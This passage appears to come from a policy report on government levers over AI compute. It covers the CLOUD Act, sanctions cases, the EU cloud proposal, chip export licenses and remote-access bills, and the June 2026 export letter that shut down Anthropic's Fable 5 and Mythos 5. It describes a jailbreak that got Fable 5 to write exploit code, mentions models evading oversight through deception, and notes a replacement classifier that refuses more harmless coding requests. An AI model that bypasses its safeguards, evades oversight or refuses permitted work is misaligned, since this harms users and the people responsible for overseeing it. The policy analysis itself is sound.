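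*AI Compute Sovereignty*, a study from the universities of Oxford and Aalto, examines where data centers are and the nationalities of the cloud companies and chip vendors. It covers nine public cloud companies with about 70% of the world market. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, the researchers counted 225 cloud regions, or clusters of large data centers, of which 132 had AI chips. Those 132 were in only 33 countries, 24 of which had infrastructure for training models. Governments elsewhere have none of these companies' AI-equipped cloud regions on their territory, so they have little to regulate under the territorial principle. The count excludes sites outside the public cloud, including most of the campuses that companies build for a single developer.

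Chip origin would give the United States the widest reach. In the data on 775 projects, every AI project whose GPUs are known used American designs.

### What the CLOUD Act reaches

The CLOUD Act of 2018 is the best-known American law on data held abroad. It grew out of a drug investigation in which prosecutors had a warrant for emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin. Microsoft refused to hand them over, and the dispute was before the Supreme Court when Congress passed the Act. Companies that offer communications, storage or computing services to the public must now preserve or disclose data in their possession or control, wherever it is. Foreign companies must also comply if American courts have jurisdiction over them.

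Investigators still need legal process to get the data, generally a warrant if they want the contents of a customer's files. The warrant requires probable cause that the files contain evidence of a crime. Training a large model is not itself a federal crime, so prosecutors would need to suspect some other offense, such as theft of model weights or an export violation.

With such a warrant, the act could help establish what a training run was. An American operator might have to hand over a customer's code and logs from a site in Norway, or preserve them before the customer deletes them. But if the customer encrypts its files and keeps the keys, the operator may have nothing readable to disclose, and the act doesn't require it to break the encryption. A bare-metal operator might also argue that it doesn't control the data on its customer's machines.

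The act doesn't let officials stop a computation or order an operator to refuse a customer, switch off a cluster or limit the size of a training run. Richardson and colleagues point out that China, like the US, has laws that require its companies to hand over data from abroad.

### Nayara Energy

Sanctions can go further than the CLOUD Act because they can make an operator stop serving a customer. On July 18, 2025, the EU sanctioned the Indian oil refiner Nayara Energy, mainly because the Russian oil company Rosneft held a 49.13% stake in it, according to WorldECR (2025). Microsoft then cut off Nayara's email, Teams messaging and other services.

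In a statement quoted by S&P Global, Nayara called Microsoft's suspension of services a "unilateral interpretation" of the sanctions and said it had lost access to its own data. It asked the Delhi High Court to order Microsoft to restore the services, arguing that Microsoft had broken its contract. The court issued notice to Microsoft on July 28. Microsoft restored everything at 10 a.m. on July 30, before the hearing, according to Rediff (2025).

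Microsoft, an American company, interrupted service to an Indian customer because of European law, which one could not have predicted from the company's nationality. EU sanctions bind companies incorporated in the EU and any business done there, and Microsoft has large European subsidiaries. India says it does not recognize unilateral sanctions, and its courts have power over Microsoft's business in India.

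The court only recorded that Microsoft had resolved Nayara's immediate complaint, and allowed Nayara to return if the problem recurred. It did not decide whether the EU sanctions applied to services in India, though Nayara described the outcome as a decision in its favor. After restoring the services, Microsoft said it was still discussing the matter, according to The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara, Lawsuit Disposed Of*.

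The interruption affected Nayara's office software. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes the refinery's reduced output at the time to a lack of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts. A developer that lost its cloud service for the same few days would have had to halt any training run that used it.

### The prosecutor's email

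In February 2025, President Trump authorized sanctions against officials of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, which had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. The court's prosecutor, Karim Khan, was the first target. The sanctions prohibit Americans and American companies from providing services to anyone they target.

The Associated Press reported in May that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account and moved to a Swiss service. Microsoft said it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court, but acknowledged that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to Khan's "disconnection". It is unclear from the public statements whether Microsoft disabled the account or the court did so to protect the rest of its service.

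On either account, an American order about one person affected a service in the Netherlands, and Dutch jurisdiction did not prevent it. But when the United States sanctioned four of the court's judges in June, Microsoft said it had left their email accounts running. The court later decided to replace its Microsoft office software with openDesk, a German open-source product.

If the US government imposed similar sanctions on a foreign AI developer, American cloud companies would have to stop serving it in every country. The government could therefore stop a training run on machines rented from those companies, wherever the machines are. But these sanctions are meant for foreign threats, so they would be poorly suited to use against OpenAI or Anthropic.

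### Sovereign clouds

American cloud companies have responded to such fears with "sovereign" services for foreign governments. AWS has set up a separate European cloud with its own German companies and staff in the EU. Microsoft promised in April 2025 to go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its cloud operations in Europe, and to keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland. These measures make interference harder, but Amazon and Microsoft still own the businesses and remain subject to American law. In June 2025, a Microsoft executive told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without France's consent, though he said this had never happened.

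Another approach is to have a domestic company operate the foreign provider's technology. In France, the defense company Thales controls S3NS, which runs Google's cloud technology, and Orange and Capgemini own Bleu, which runs Microsoft's. The United States could not bind these operators on the basis of nationality alone. It could still forbid Google or Microsoft to supply software updates, which would probably make the service less secure over time. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* finds that such products can increase domestic control over infrastructure and data but often rearrange a country's dependence on foreign companies.

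### The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act

In June 2026, the European Commission proposed the *Cloud and AI Development Act*, which would make governments consider who controls their cloud providers. The proposal points out that three non-EU companies control over 70% of the European cloud market, and argues that their existing sovereign services do not solve the problem of foreign law. Nine days later, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, which gave the proposal new urgency, according to Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans*.

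The proposal would create four "assurance levels" for cloud services that public bodies buy:

- **Level 1** requires the provider to have an establishment in the EU and to keep its infrastructure and customer data there. Nearly all cloud services for the public sector would have to meet it, and providers could assess themselves.
- **Level 2** allows foreign ownership if the provider can show an independent auditor that a foreign state or parent company cannot get at customers' data or disrupt the service.
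- **Level 3** excludes providers under foreign control, unless the Commission has approved the country concerned.
- **Level 4** removes that exception and also requires the provider to have effective control over its software.

Member states would decide which public activities need more than level 1. At level 2, the European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) also require a provider to show that its foreign owner can't make it apply another country's sanctions, unless European or national law accepts them. This condition seems aimed at cases like Khan's, but it would not prevent another case like Nayara's, in which the sanctions were the EU's own. An American parent probably could not lawfully promise to ignore American sanctions, so a lot would depend on how strictly auditors apply the test.

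The United States would have trouble qualifying for the exception at level 3. Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026) explains that an approved country must not be able to force cloud companies to degrade or disrupt their services, and American sanctions can force them to do so.

Warso and Irion (2026), in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, expect the law to preserve the status quo. They put about 70% of public sector activities at level 1 and think level 2 would leave room for the American companies' sovereign clouds. By contrast, an American-based industry group objects that the proposal is unfair to foreign companies (Peters, 2026, *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation*). The Commission argues that world trade rules on government purchasing allow restrictions that protect public order.

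The proposal is not yet law, because the European Parliament and the member states' governments both have to approve it. Parliament presented a report on it on November 11, according to Euronews' *La UE quiere más soberanía en la nube y la IA* (2026). A week later, the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) still listed it as legislation in progress.

Even if the proposal passes, its assurance levels will apply mainly to what public bodies buy. Microsoft could still rent machines in Europe to OpenAI for training without meeting any of them. Other parts of the proposal would affect frontier compute more. They would create zones where data centers get permits within 12 months and set a goal of tripling the EU's data center capacity in five to seven years. European governments would then have territorial jurisdiction over more machines, including those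 that American companies run.

The assurance levels cover software but not hardware. A European-owned provider could therefore qualify for level 4 while using Nvidia chips that it might need an American license to obtain.

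## Export licenses on chips and computing services

A cloud company in France can usually buy Nvidia's most advanced chips without a US export license, but the Saudi company Humain needs one to install them in Saudi Arabia. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which sales need a license and what the buyer must promise to get one. Some of these promises last as long as the buyer has the chips, so a license can give the US government some continuing control over how a foreign data center operates.

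### How a license attaches to a chip

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorizes controls on exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. An exporter first checks whether BIS's regulations cover the chip. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), the regulations cover everything in the United States, American products anywhere in the world, and some foreign-made products that contain American parts or come directly from American technology. They apply to Nvidia's chips even though its main supplier makes them in Taiwan.

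The exporter then looks up the chip on BIS's Commerce Control List, where entry 3A090 covers advanced AI chips. The main test multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is about 15,800. The entry covers any chip that scores 4,800 or more, and some that score lower.

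Exporting a listed chip requires a license for some destinations, including China, Russia, Saudi Arabia and the UAE, but not for Norway or Japan. Microsoft can therefore equip the Narvik site without a license. But a company headquartered in China generally needs a license wherever it wants to install the chips.

The end use or end user can also trigger a license requirement. An exporter needs a license if it knows that a chip will support foreign weapons of mass destruction or the military intelligence services of certain countries. BIS can also send a company an "is-informed" letter requiring a license for a specific export, even if the published rules do not require one. The Commerce Department used such a letter in June 2026 to make Anthropic withdraw two models.

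The Commerce, Defense, State and Energy departments review license applications. An executive order gives them up to 90 days to decide or to send a dispute to the president, not counting the time the applicant takes to answer questions.

If the departments approve the sale, they can attach conditions. The license holder must tell the buyer and any other party about the conditions that apply to them, and BIS can require their written acceptance. A company that breaks the conditions risks a fine of up to twice the value of the transaction, and managers who deliberately break them can go to prison. BIS can also cut a company off from American goods altogether.

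BIS can suspend or revoke a license without notice, which would stop chips that have not yet shipped but would not switch off servers already running. For those servers, the US government has to rely on penalties and the buyer's need for more chips, repairs and software updates.

### What Gulf buyers have promised

Reuters reported in May 2025 that the UAE might import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year under a preliminary agreement. A fifth would go to G42 and the rest to American companies. The Commerce Department said it and the UAE would jointly regulate access to computing power at the planned Abu Dhabi campus.

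American operators got licenses first. Axios reported in December 2024 that the department had approved chip exports to a data center Microsoft runs in the UAE, and Microsoft announced further licenses in November 2025. Later that month, the department approved sales to G42 and Humain themselves, each for up to the equivalent of 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Together, these two approvals cover less computing power than the Abilene campus has.

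| Subject | Known conditions | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|
| Who operates | Microsoft runs the site that its 2024 license covered | Whether G42 and Humain need an American partner to run their chips |
| Who may be a customer | The Abu Dhabi campus is reserved for American hyperscalers and cloud companies that the governments approve | The list of approved companies, and whom they may serve in turn |
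| Security | Microsoft must keep out people from countries under an American arms embargo and restrict access by Chinese organizations. G42 and Humain must meet "rigorous" requirements | The standards for G42 and Humain, and who inspects their sites |
| Reporting | G42 and Humain must report to BIS | What they report, how often, and whether it includes training runs |

The gaps exist mostly because American law keeps license applications and related information confidential unless the Commerce Department decides that releasing them is in the national interest. The known license conditions are meant to keep Chinese organizations from accessing the chips. None limits the size of a training run or requires a company to stop one.

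The US government has more say over who uses data centers in Abu Dhabi than in Abilene, where no one needed a license to install the chips. If the governments refuse to approve a customer, it cannot use the Abu Dhabi campus, no matter how much it offers to pay G42.

Since January 2026, BIS has considered licenses to export chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, and the Chinese buyer must show that it screens customers to prevent unauthorized remote access. The screening requirement limits whom the buyer may rent chips to. BIS could also license chips on the condition that their owner sells computing power only to developers that meet safety standards.

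### Trusted data centers and the Diffusion Rule

In September 2024, BIS created a program for trusted data centers in countries to which chip exports need a license. A data center that passed a review of its security, customers and ownership could receive chips without a separate license for each shipment. In return, its owner had to keep records, report regularly and allow American officials to inspect the site. These conditions resembled those in a CFIUS mitigation agreement, but they could apply without a foreign investor or an American company.

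The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, set up a worldwide licensing system that divided countries into three groups. The United States and 18 close partners could continue to buy chips freely. China and other countries under an American arms embargo remained largely shut out. Most other countries could import a total of about 50,000 H100-equivalents each through 2027, and companies trusted by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could import more.

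The rule would have required a cloud company that wanted permission to build in many countries to keep at least 75% of its AI computing power in the United States and the partner countries, and no more than 7% in any other single country. An American company would also have had to keep at least half in the United States. The rule would therefore have affected where a company put all its machines, including those that needed no export license.

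The rule also covered the unpublished weights of closed models if training took more than 10^26 FLOP, an unusual criterion for an export rule. Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) describes these controls as the first export restrictions on model weights.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule. Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* notes that the head of BIS told staff not to enforce it in the meantime. In June 2026, Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* still described the rule as subject to a policy of non-enforcement, so it seems to have lost its effect without a formal repeal.

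The administration went back to deciding large sales individually and added some guidance. Among other things, if a buyer's data center would need more than 10 megawatts, BIS told exporters to check whether it can run the chips ordered. That much power could run about 12,000 H100-equivalents at Abilene's level of efficiency. Representative Gabe Amo complained in January 2026 that Trump had "failed to replace" the rule with a new framework, according to the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026). He also accused Trump of auctioning chips to Saudi Arabia and the UAE without regard for security.

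Case-by-case licensing lets officials tailor conditions to each site and change their minds quickly. But a buyer can't know in advance what a license will require, and outsiders can't check whether two similar buyers got the same terms.

### Renting a chip in place

A Chinese developer that can't import an H100 may be able to rent one in another country. BIS has generally not treated this as an export, because the chip stays where it is and the customer only sends it work over the internet.

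This position rests on three opinions that BIS wrote in response to companies' questions. In 2009 it concluded that its regulations do not cover the service of providing computing capacity, and that the provider is not the exporter of the data its customer produces. A 2011 opinion let cloud companies employ foreign technicians without getting a license for each one who might have access to customers' controlled data. BIS (2014) restated the 2009 position in an opinion about software that customers use in the cloud without downloading it.

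The opinions answered narrow questions, and Latham & Watkins points out that BIS never meant them as a complete set of rules for the cloud. BIS included an exception from the start, warning in its opinion on grid and cloud computing that a provider could still need a license if it knew its service would directly assist certain weapons activities. "Knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a provider can't avoid the requirement by ignoring obvious signs.

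In May 2025, BIS (2025) applied this idea to AI training. It warned that access to advanced chips for training could help the military intelligence services or weapons programs of China and other countries under an arms embargo. *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule*, a note by the law firm Wiley, explains that a company may need a license to sell chips to a foreign cloud provider if it knows that the provider will train models for those services or programs. Americans who knowingly support such training may also need a license, even if no chips are transferred.

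The guidance and the opinions are consistent because both depend on what the provider knows about the customer's purpose. The guidance does not cover a Chinese company that rents chips to train an ordinary chatbot, however large the training run. A bare-metal operator like CoreWeave, which has promised OpenAI not to look at its data, may know very little about what a customer is training.

Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) describes how companies have built businesses on this gap by putting data centers in parts of Southeast Asia and the Middle East where chips are easier to get, and renting them to customers in China. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites reports that China could be renting 670,000 H100-equivalents, which would increase the advanced AI compute it can use by about 60%. That amount is more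 than half of the compute Anthropic used at the end of 2025.

### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS require a license to use a chip over a network. The House passed one version in January 2026 by 369 to 22. A narrower version, U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), has been in the Senate Banking Committee since December 2025.

| | House version | Senate version |
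|---|---|---|
| Users | Any foreign person | Governments, companies and people of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea |
| Items | Anything under BIS's regulations | Only items on the Commerce Control List |
| Services | Any network connection | Rented computing infrastructure |
| Risk that Commerce must find | Use "could pose a serious risk" to security or foreign policy | Use "has demonstrated a serious risk" |
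| Duration | No end date | 10 years |

One of the Senate version's examples of a dangerous use is training a model that "evades human control or oversight" through deception. This example is unusually close to the concerns of AI safety researchers, and would let BIS act over a model that might escape control even if nobody planned to use it as a weapon. But the user would have to come from a listed country, and the words "has demonstrated" would make it hard for BIS to act before a training run had produced a dangerous model.

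The House version is better suited to precaution, because the Commerce Department would only have to find that a use could be dangerous. It is also much broader than its supporters suggested. Representative Michael Baumgartner told the House that the bill was about users from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, but only the Senate version contains that limit.

Read literally, the House version covers some training inside the United States. A foreign engineer in San Francisco who works on a cluster in Texas is a foreign person using a chip from another location. BIS could try to require a license for that work, although the sponsors say they want to stop Chinese companies from renting chips. The Senate version excludes such work because it covers only access from outside the United States.

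IAPS thinks the Senate version is too narrow because it covers customers who rent machines and run their own software, but not those who train models on a service that the cloud company manages. A restricted developer could switch to a managed service. IAPS also notes that the House version seems to cover finished software in the cloud, which could give BIS clear authority over access to American AI models.

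Neither version would restrict anyone until BIS wrote regulations specifying which chips, users and purposes need a license. Latham & Watkins advises companies to prepare for losing cloud access while a license application is pending, so such rules could abruptly interrupt a training run.

Another bill, the Cloud Security Act, would help BIS learn about suspicious customers. Two members of the House introduced it in June 2026, and it would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). A company with confidentiality terms like CoreWeave's might be afraid to report a customer unless the law clearly protected it from being sued by that customer. Mandatory know-your-customer rules would go further by requiring cloud companies to check who their customers are.

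### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act addresses chips that go missing after export. A version the House Rules Committee (2025) published in August 2025 would make the Commerce Department require a location-checking mechanism on advanced chips before export, and would make license holders report problems such as diversion to BIS. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*.

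One way to check a chip's location is to time its replies. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key. Signals in optical fiber cover about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply that arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sends its message shows that the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometers away along the cable. Timing replies to several servers can narrow the location enough to distinguish Malaysia from northern China, but it does not show what the chip is computing.

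The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for AI safety laws, argues that location checks would let BIS approve more exports without losing track of chips. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* objects that the checks would give attackers a new way into the systems that use the chips. The severity of this risk depends on the design, because a chip that only answers timing messages exposes much less than one that accepts commands from outside.

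By December 2026, the bill was close to becoming law. Republican and Democratic leaders had agreed to include it in the annual defense bill with two other measures, and Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval they needed on December 3. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the measure would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips abroad.

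The AI Overwatch Act, which is in the same package, would block sales of chips like Nvidia's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to stop licenses for some other sales. It also includes language against Chinese companies remotely using chips in foreign data centers, so part of the Remote Access Security Act could pass this way. The White House opposed the package in August, according to Semafor. Neither chamber had voted on the final defense bill by December 5.

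### China's draft controls

China also wants to license exports of AI. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that on October 16 the commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, AI agents and computing clusters. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of these technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

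Under the draft, a Chinese developer would need permission to deploy a restricted model on machines abroad, but not to keep the model in China and let foreign customers use it through a website, app or API. The draft therefore treats remote access much as BIS's old opinions do, controlling the movement of the technology but allowing the service.

The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or research papers, and promises simpler licensing for open-source exports. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one of its aims is to prevent misuse.

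If China adopts the draft, a Chinese developer that rents American chips in Southeast Asia might need China's permission to move its model there and United States permission to use the chips. China could then prevent a restricted model from reaching the site, but it would have no similar power over an American company's model on the same machines.

### Could a license carry safety duties?

The argument for using export licenses to make AI safer has four premises:

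1. Developers in most countries need American-designed chips to train frontier models.
2. BIS can set conditions that continue to bind the buyer after delivery.
3. It already uses them to influence who operates the chips and who rents them.
4. A duty to report large training runs, or to stop one when an agency finds it dangerous, could take the same form.

The first three premises are fairly solid, and Richardson and colleagues' data on chip origins support the first. The fourth is plausible for a duty to report, since G42 and Humain already report to BIS, but a duty to stop would be new. The license would have to specify which agency decides, on what evidence, and how quickly the operator must act.

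However, the scheme would not cover most of the computing that matters. Oracle needed no export license for the chips in Abilene, and the leading American developers do much of their training in the United States. A license for Humain could impose strict safety duties while OpenAI trained a more dangerous model in Texas under no such duties.

BIS could reduce this problem by making export licenses conditional on a company's domestic conduct. The Diffusion Rule did something similar by requiring American cloud companies to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. Microsoft wants licenses for the Gulf and might agree to report large training runs at all its sites in exchange. A developer that uses only American data centers would have no reason to agree.

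License conditions are also hard to enforce. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told senators on December 3, 2026, that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. If BIS can't always find out which country a chip is in, it will have even more trouble finding out what the chip computes.

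The large Gulf sites should be easier to supervise than smugglers, because a campus that uses hundreds of megawatts can't be hidden and its owner wants more chips next year. Nvidia announced in November that smaller cloud companies outside the United States must adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for American audits. Inspectors would still need the operator's logs to check a report about a training run, and a license would have to expressly give them access to those logs.

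The Export Control Reform Act also limits what conditions a license can carry, because its purposes are to protect national security and advance foreign policy. A condition meant to stop a foreign company from training a model that could design biological weapons fits those purposes well, but one meant to protect the company's own users from bad medical advice probably doesn't. A condition meant to keep a model from escaping human control falls somewhere in between. The Senate's version of the Remote Access Security Act would help justify such a condition by naming loss of control as a security concern.

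This limit may be weaker in practice than it looks. The act exempts most of BIS's decisions from the ordinary rules for challenging agencies in court, and a buyer that wants chips has little reason to sue over the license conditions. Both make it easier to impose safety duties, but also easier for officials to use a license for purposes that Congress never intended.

Buyers might turn to other suppliers if the conditions became too strict. The CAIS Action Fund argues that broad export restrictions can increase demand for Chinese chips. BIS tried to discourage this switch in May 2025 by warning that using certain Huawei AI chips could violate American export rules.

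So far, Gulf buyers have accepted substantial conditions to get American chips. G42 promised to remove Chinese equipment from its systems, and it shares the Abu Dhabi campus with American operators. Such a buyer would probably find a duty to report training runs less burdensome than switching to Chinese chips. A duty to stop a run on Washington's orders would be harder to accept, because the buyer's customers and lenders would worry that the United States might use that power in a trade dispute.

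## An export control used as a shutdown order: Anthropic in June 2026

In June 2026, the US government used an export control to take two of Anthropic's AI models out of public use. The Commerce Department sent the company an is-informed letter requiring a license before any foreign person could access the models. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones, so it turned the models off for everyone.

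### The letter of June 12

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They share one underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and used smaller AI systems, called classifiers, to block requests that looked like hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organizations for defending computer systems. A person close to the company said the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

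Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its compute, then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get around its safeguards. Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of the researchers' report.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12. The company had to apply for an individual license before any export, re-export or in-country transfer of either model "until further notice", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a copy of Bloomberg's report. The requirement included "deemed exports", which means giving controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States, so it applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened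 criminal and civil penalties for noncompliance.

American citizens and permanent residents could still lawfully use both models. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the letter did not order a general shutdown. But Anthropic had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so it disabled both models within hours and left its other models running.

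The two sides disagree about how much warning the company had. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented an Anthropic customer against the government. A senior White House official called the controls a last resort after officials had spent hours "begging" Anthropic to work with them, according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. The person who spoke to Reuters also said the government first contacted Anthropic that Friday. Anthropic therefore seems to have had a few hours of informal warning and about 90 minutes of formal notice.

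### How the controls ended

On June 26, Lutnick sent a second letter, described in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. The letter exempted Mythos 5 from the license requirement for the organizations on an attached list, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees. Fable 5 remained under export control. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time.

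Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day. In return, the company had promised to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Anthropic's own account is more specific:

- Government evaluators will get early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards.
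- Anthropic will quickly notify the government of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
- It will provide staff and compute for joint research.
- It will help develop a voluntary security standard for the industry.

Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it refuses harmless coding requests more often.

The withdrawal was conditional. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane notes that Lutnick set no criteria for reimposing it and offered no hearing or appeal, and that the exact terms of the commitments are secret.

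### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said the jailbreak made a cyberweapon operable and accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. He also said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

Anthropic tested eight other models, including one of its smallest and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and found that each could write the same exploit demonstration. If this is right, the controls did little to keep that ability from China. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company.

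Anthropic had an obvious interest in making the jailbreak look minor. Officials may also have worried less about the demonstration than about what else the technique could unlock, because Anthropic itself says the unrestricted model finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled people. But the government has not published an evaluation that shows this. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's own assessment of the risks, as S&P Global (2026) reports. Asked who makes such assessments, he named the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

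### The two legal grounds

Commerce has regularly used is-informed letters to stop shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of the Anthropic letter unprecedented. Lutnick relied on a section of the Export Control Reform Act and a section of BIS's regulations.

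Section 4817(b)(1) of the act lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. The section expressly mentions informing a person that a license is required, which helps the government, but it applies to technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process with public comment. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether he had met the statute's consultation and public notice requirements (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

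Kessler later testified that no interagency review had taken place and that none was necessary. He explained that BIS can send an is-informed letter without formal approval from the other departments that review license applications. This general practice doesn't show that the government had properly identified Fable 5 as an emerging technology.

Section 744.22(b) of the regulations doesn't depend on that process. It lets BIS require a license for specific exports when there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick cited this risk but did not explain how those services would use the models.

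### Is using a model an export?

Both grounds require an export, re-export or in-country transfer of something the law covers. The act defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use an item. Mayer Brown objects that the letter does not identify an item for which Fable 5 is necessary. It also notes that Commerce had never treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. Model weights fit the definition better, but Anthropic's customers never receive them. They send text to Anthropic's system and get text back.

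In its published opinions, BIS treats this kind of remote use as a service outside its rules. The House voted in January to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests many lawmakers thought the agency lacked that power. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code. In 2016, BIS explained that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology.

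Commerce could answer that a model can leak through distillation, in which a developer asks it an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has often warned that Chinese laboratories do this to its models. The Harvard essay compares distillation to reconstructing a program's source code from its object code, the version that a computer runs. Such reconstruction is possible, but giving object code to a foreign person in the United States is still not a deemed export. The comparison is less useful for customers abroad, because sending them object code is an export. For them, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic sent the model, or some other controlled technology, out of the country.

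Rozenshtein suggests that a model's individual answers might qualify as technology if they contain information needed to build a cyberweapon. This theory fits the government's concern much better, since the user does receive the answer. But Lutnick imposed the license requirement on the models as a whole, and most of their answers are unrelated to weapons. Commerce would have to argue that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to separate the dangerous answers from the rest.

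Anthropic might also have used an exception for software that is widely available to the public, but that argument would be hard to reconcile with the claim that customers never receive the model.

### A worldwide rule

The letter covered foreign persons from every country, although section 744.22 concerns the military intelligence services of only a few. Commerce could defend the wider scope as a precaution, because a Chinese intelligence officer might open an account through a company in Canada. That argument works reasonably well for anonymous customers but is weaker for Anthropic's foreign employees in San Francisco, whom the company knows and can supervise.

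Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for its concern, but finds no precedent for a license requirement that covers every foreign person regardless of country or purpose. Rozenshtein thought the government's authority was at least plausible on its face, though he wrote before the letter became public. The most serious objection is that using a model on Anthropic's servers may not be an export, in which case neither section supports cutting off ordinary customers, however dangerous the model may be.

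### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its product on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued the government in Washington on June 23. It asked the court to cancel the directive, according to The Next Web (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that the company claimed a contractual right to use the model and argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act. The act shields most BIS decisions from ordinary legal challenges, so one of the few claims available was that the agency had no authority at all.

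No court ruled on the claim. Legion dropped its suit after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The government can therefore use the same legal theory again, and another short shutdown might end before a judge decides whether it was lawful. Anthropic, which had the most at stake, complied with the letter and negotiated.

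Customers' contracts may not help them much either. Spencer Fane explains that the 18-day interruption was longer than the brief outages for which providers usually give credits, but shorter than those that might let a customer terminate.

### The voluntary framework and GPT-5.6

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) explains that the order set up classified tests run by the National Security Agency and a period for the government to review models before release. The tests determine which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government up to 30 days with such a model before sharing it with trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*.

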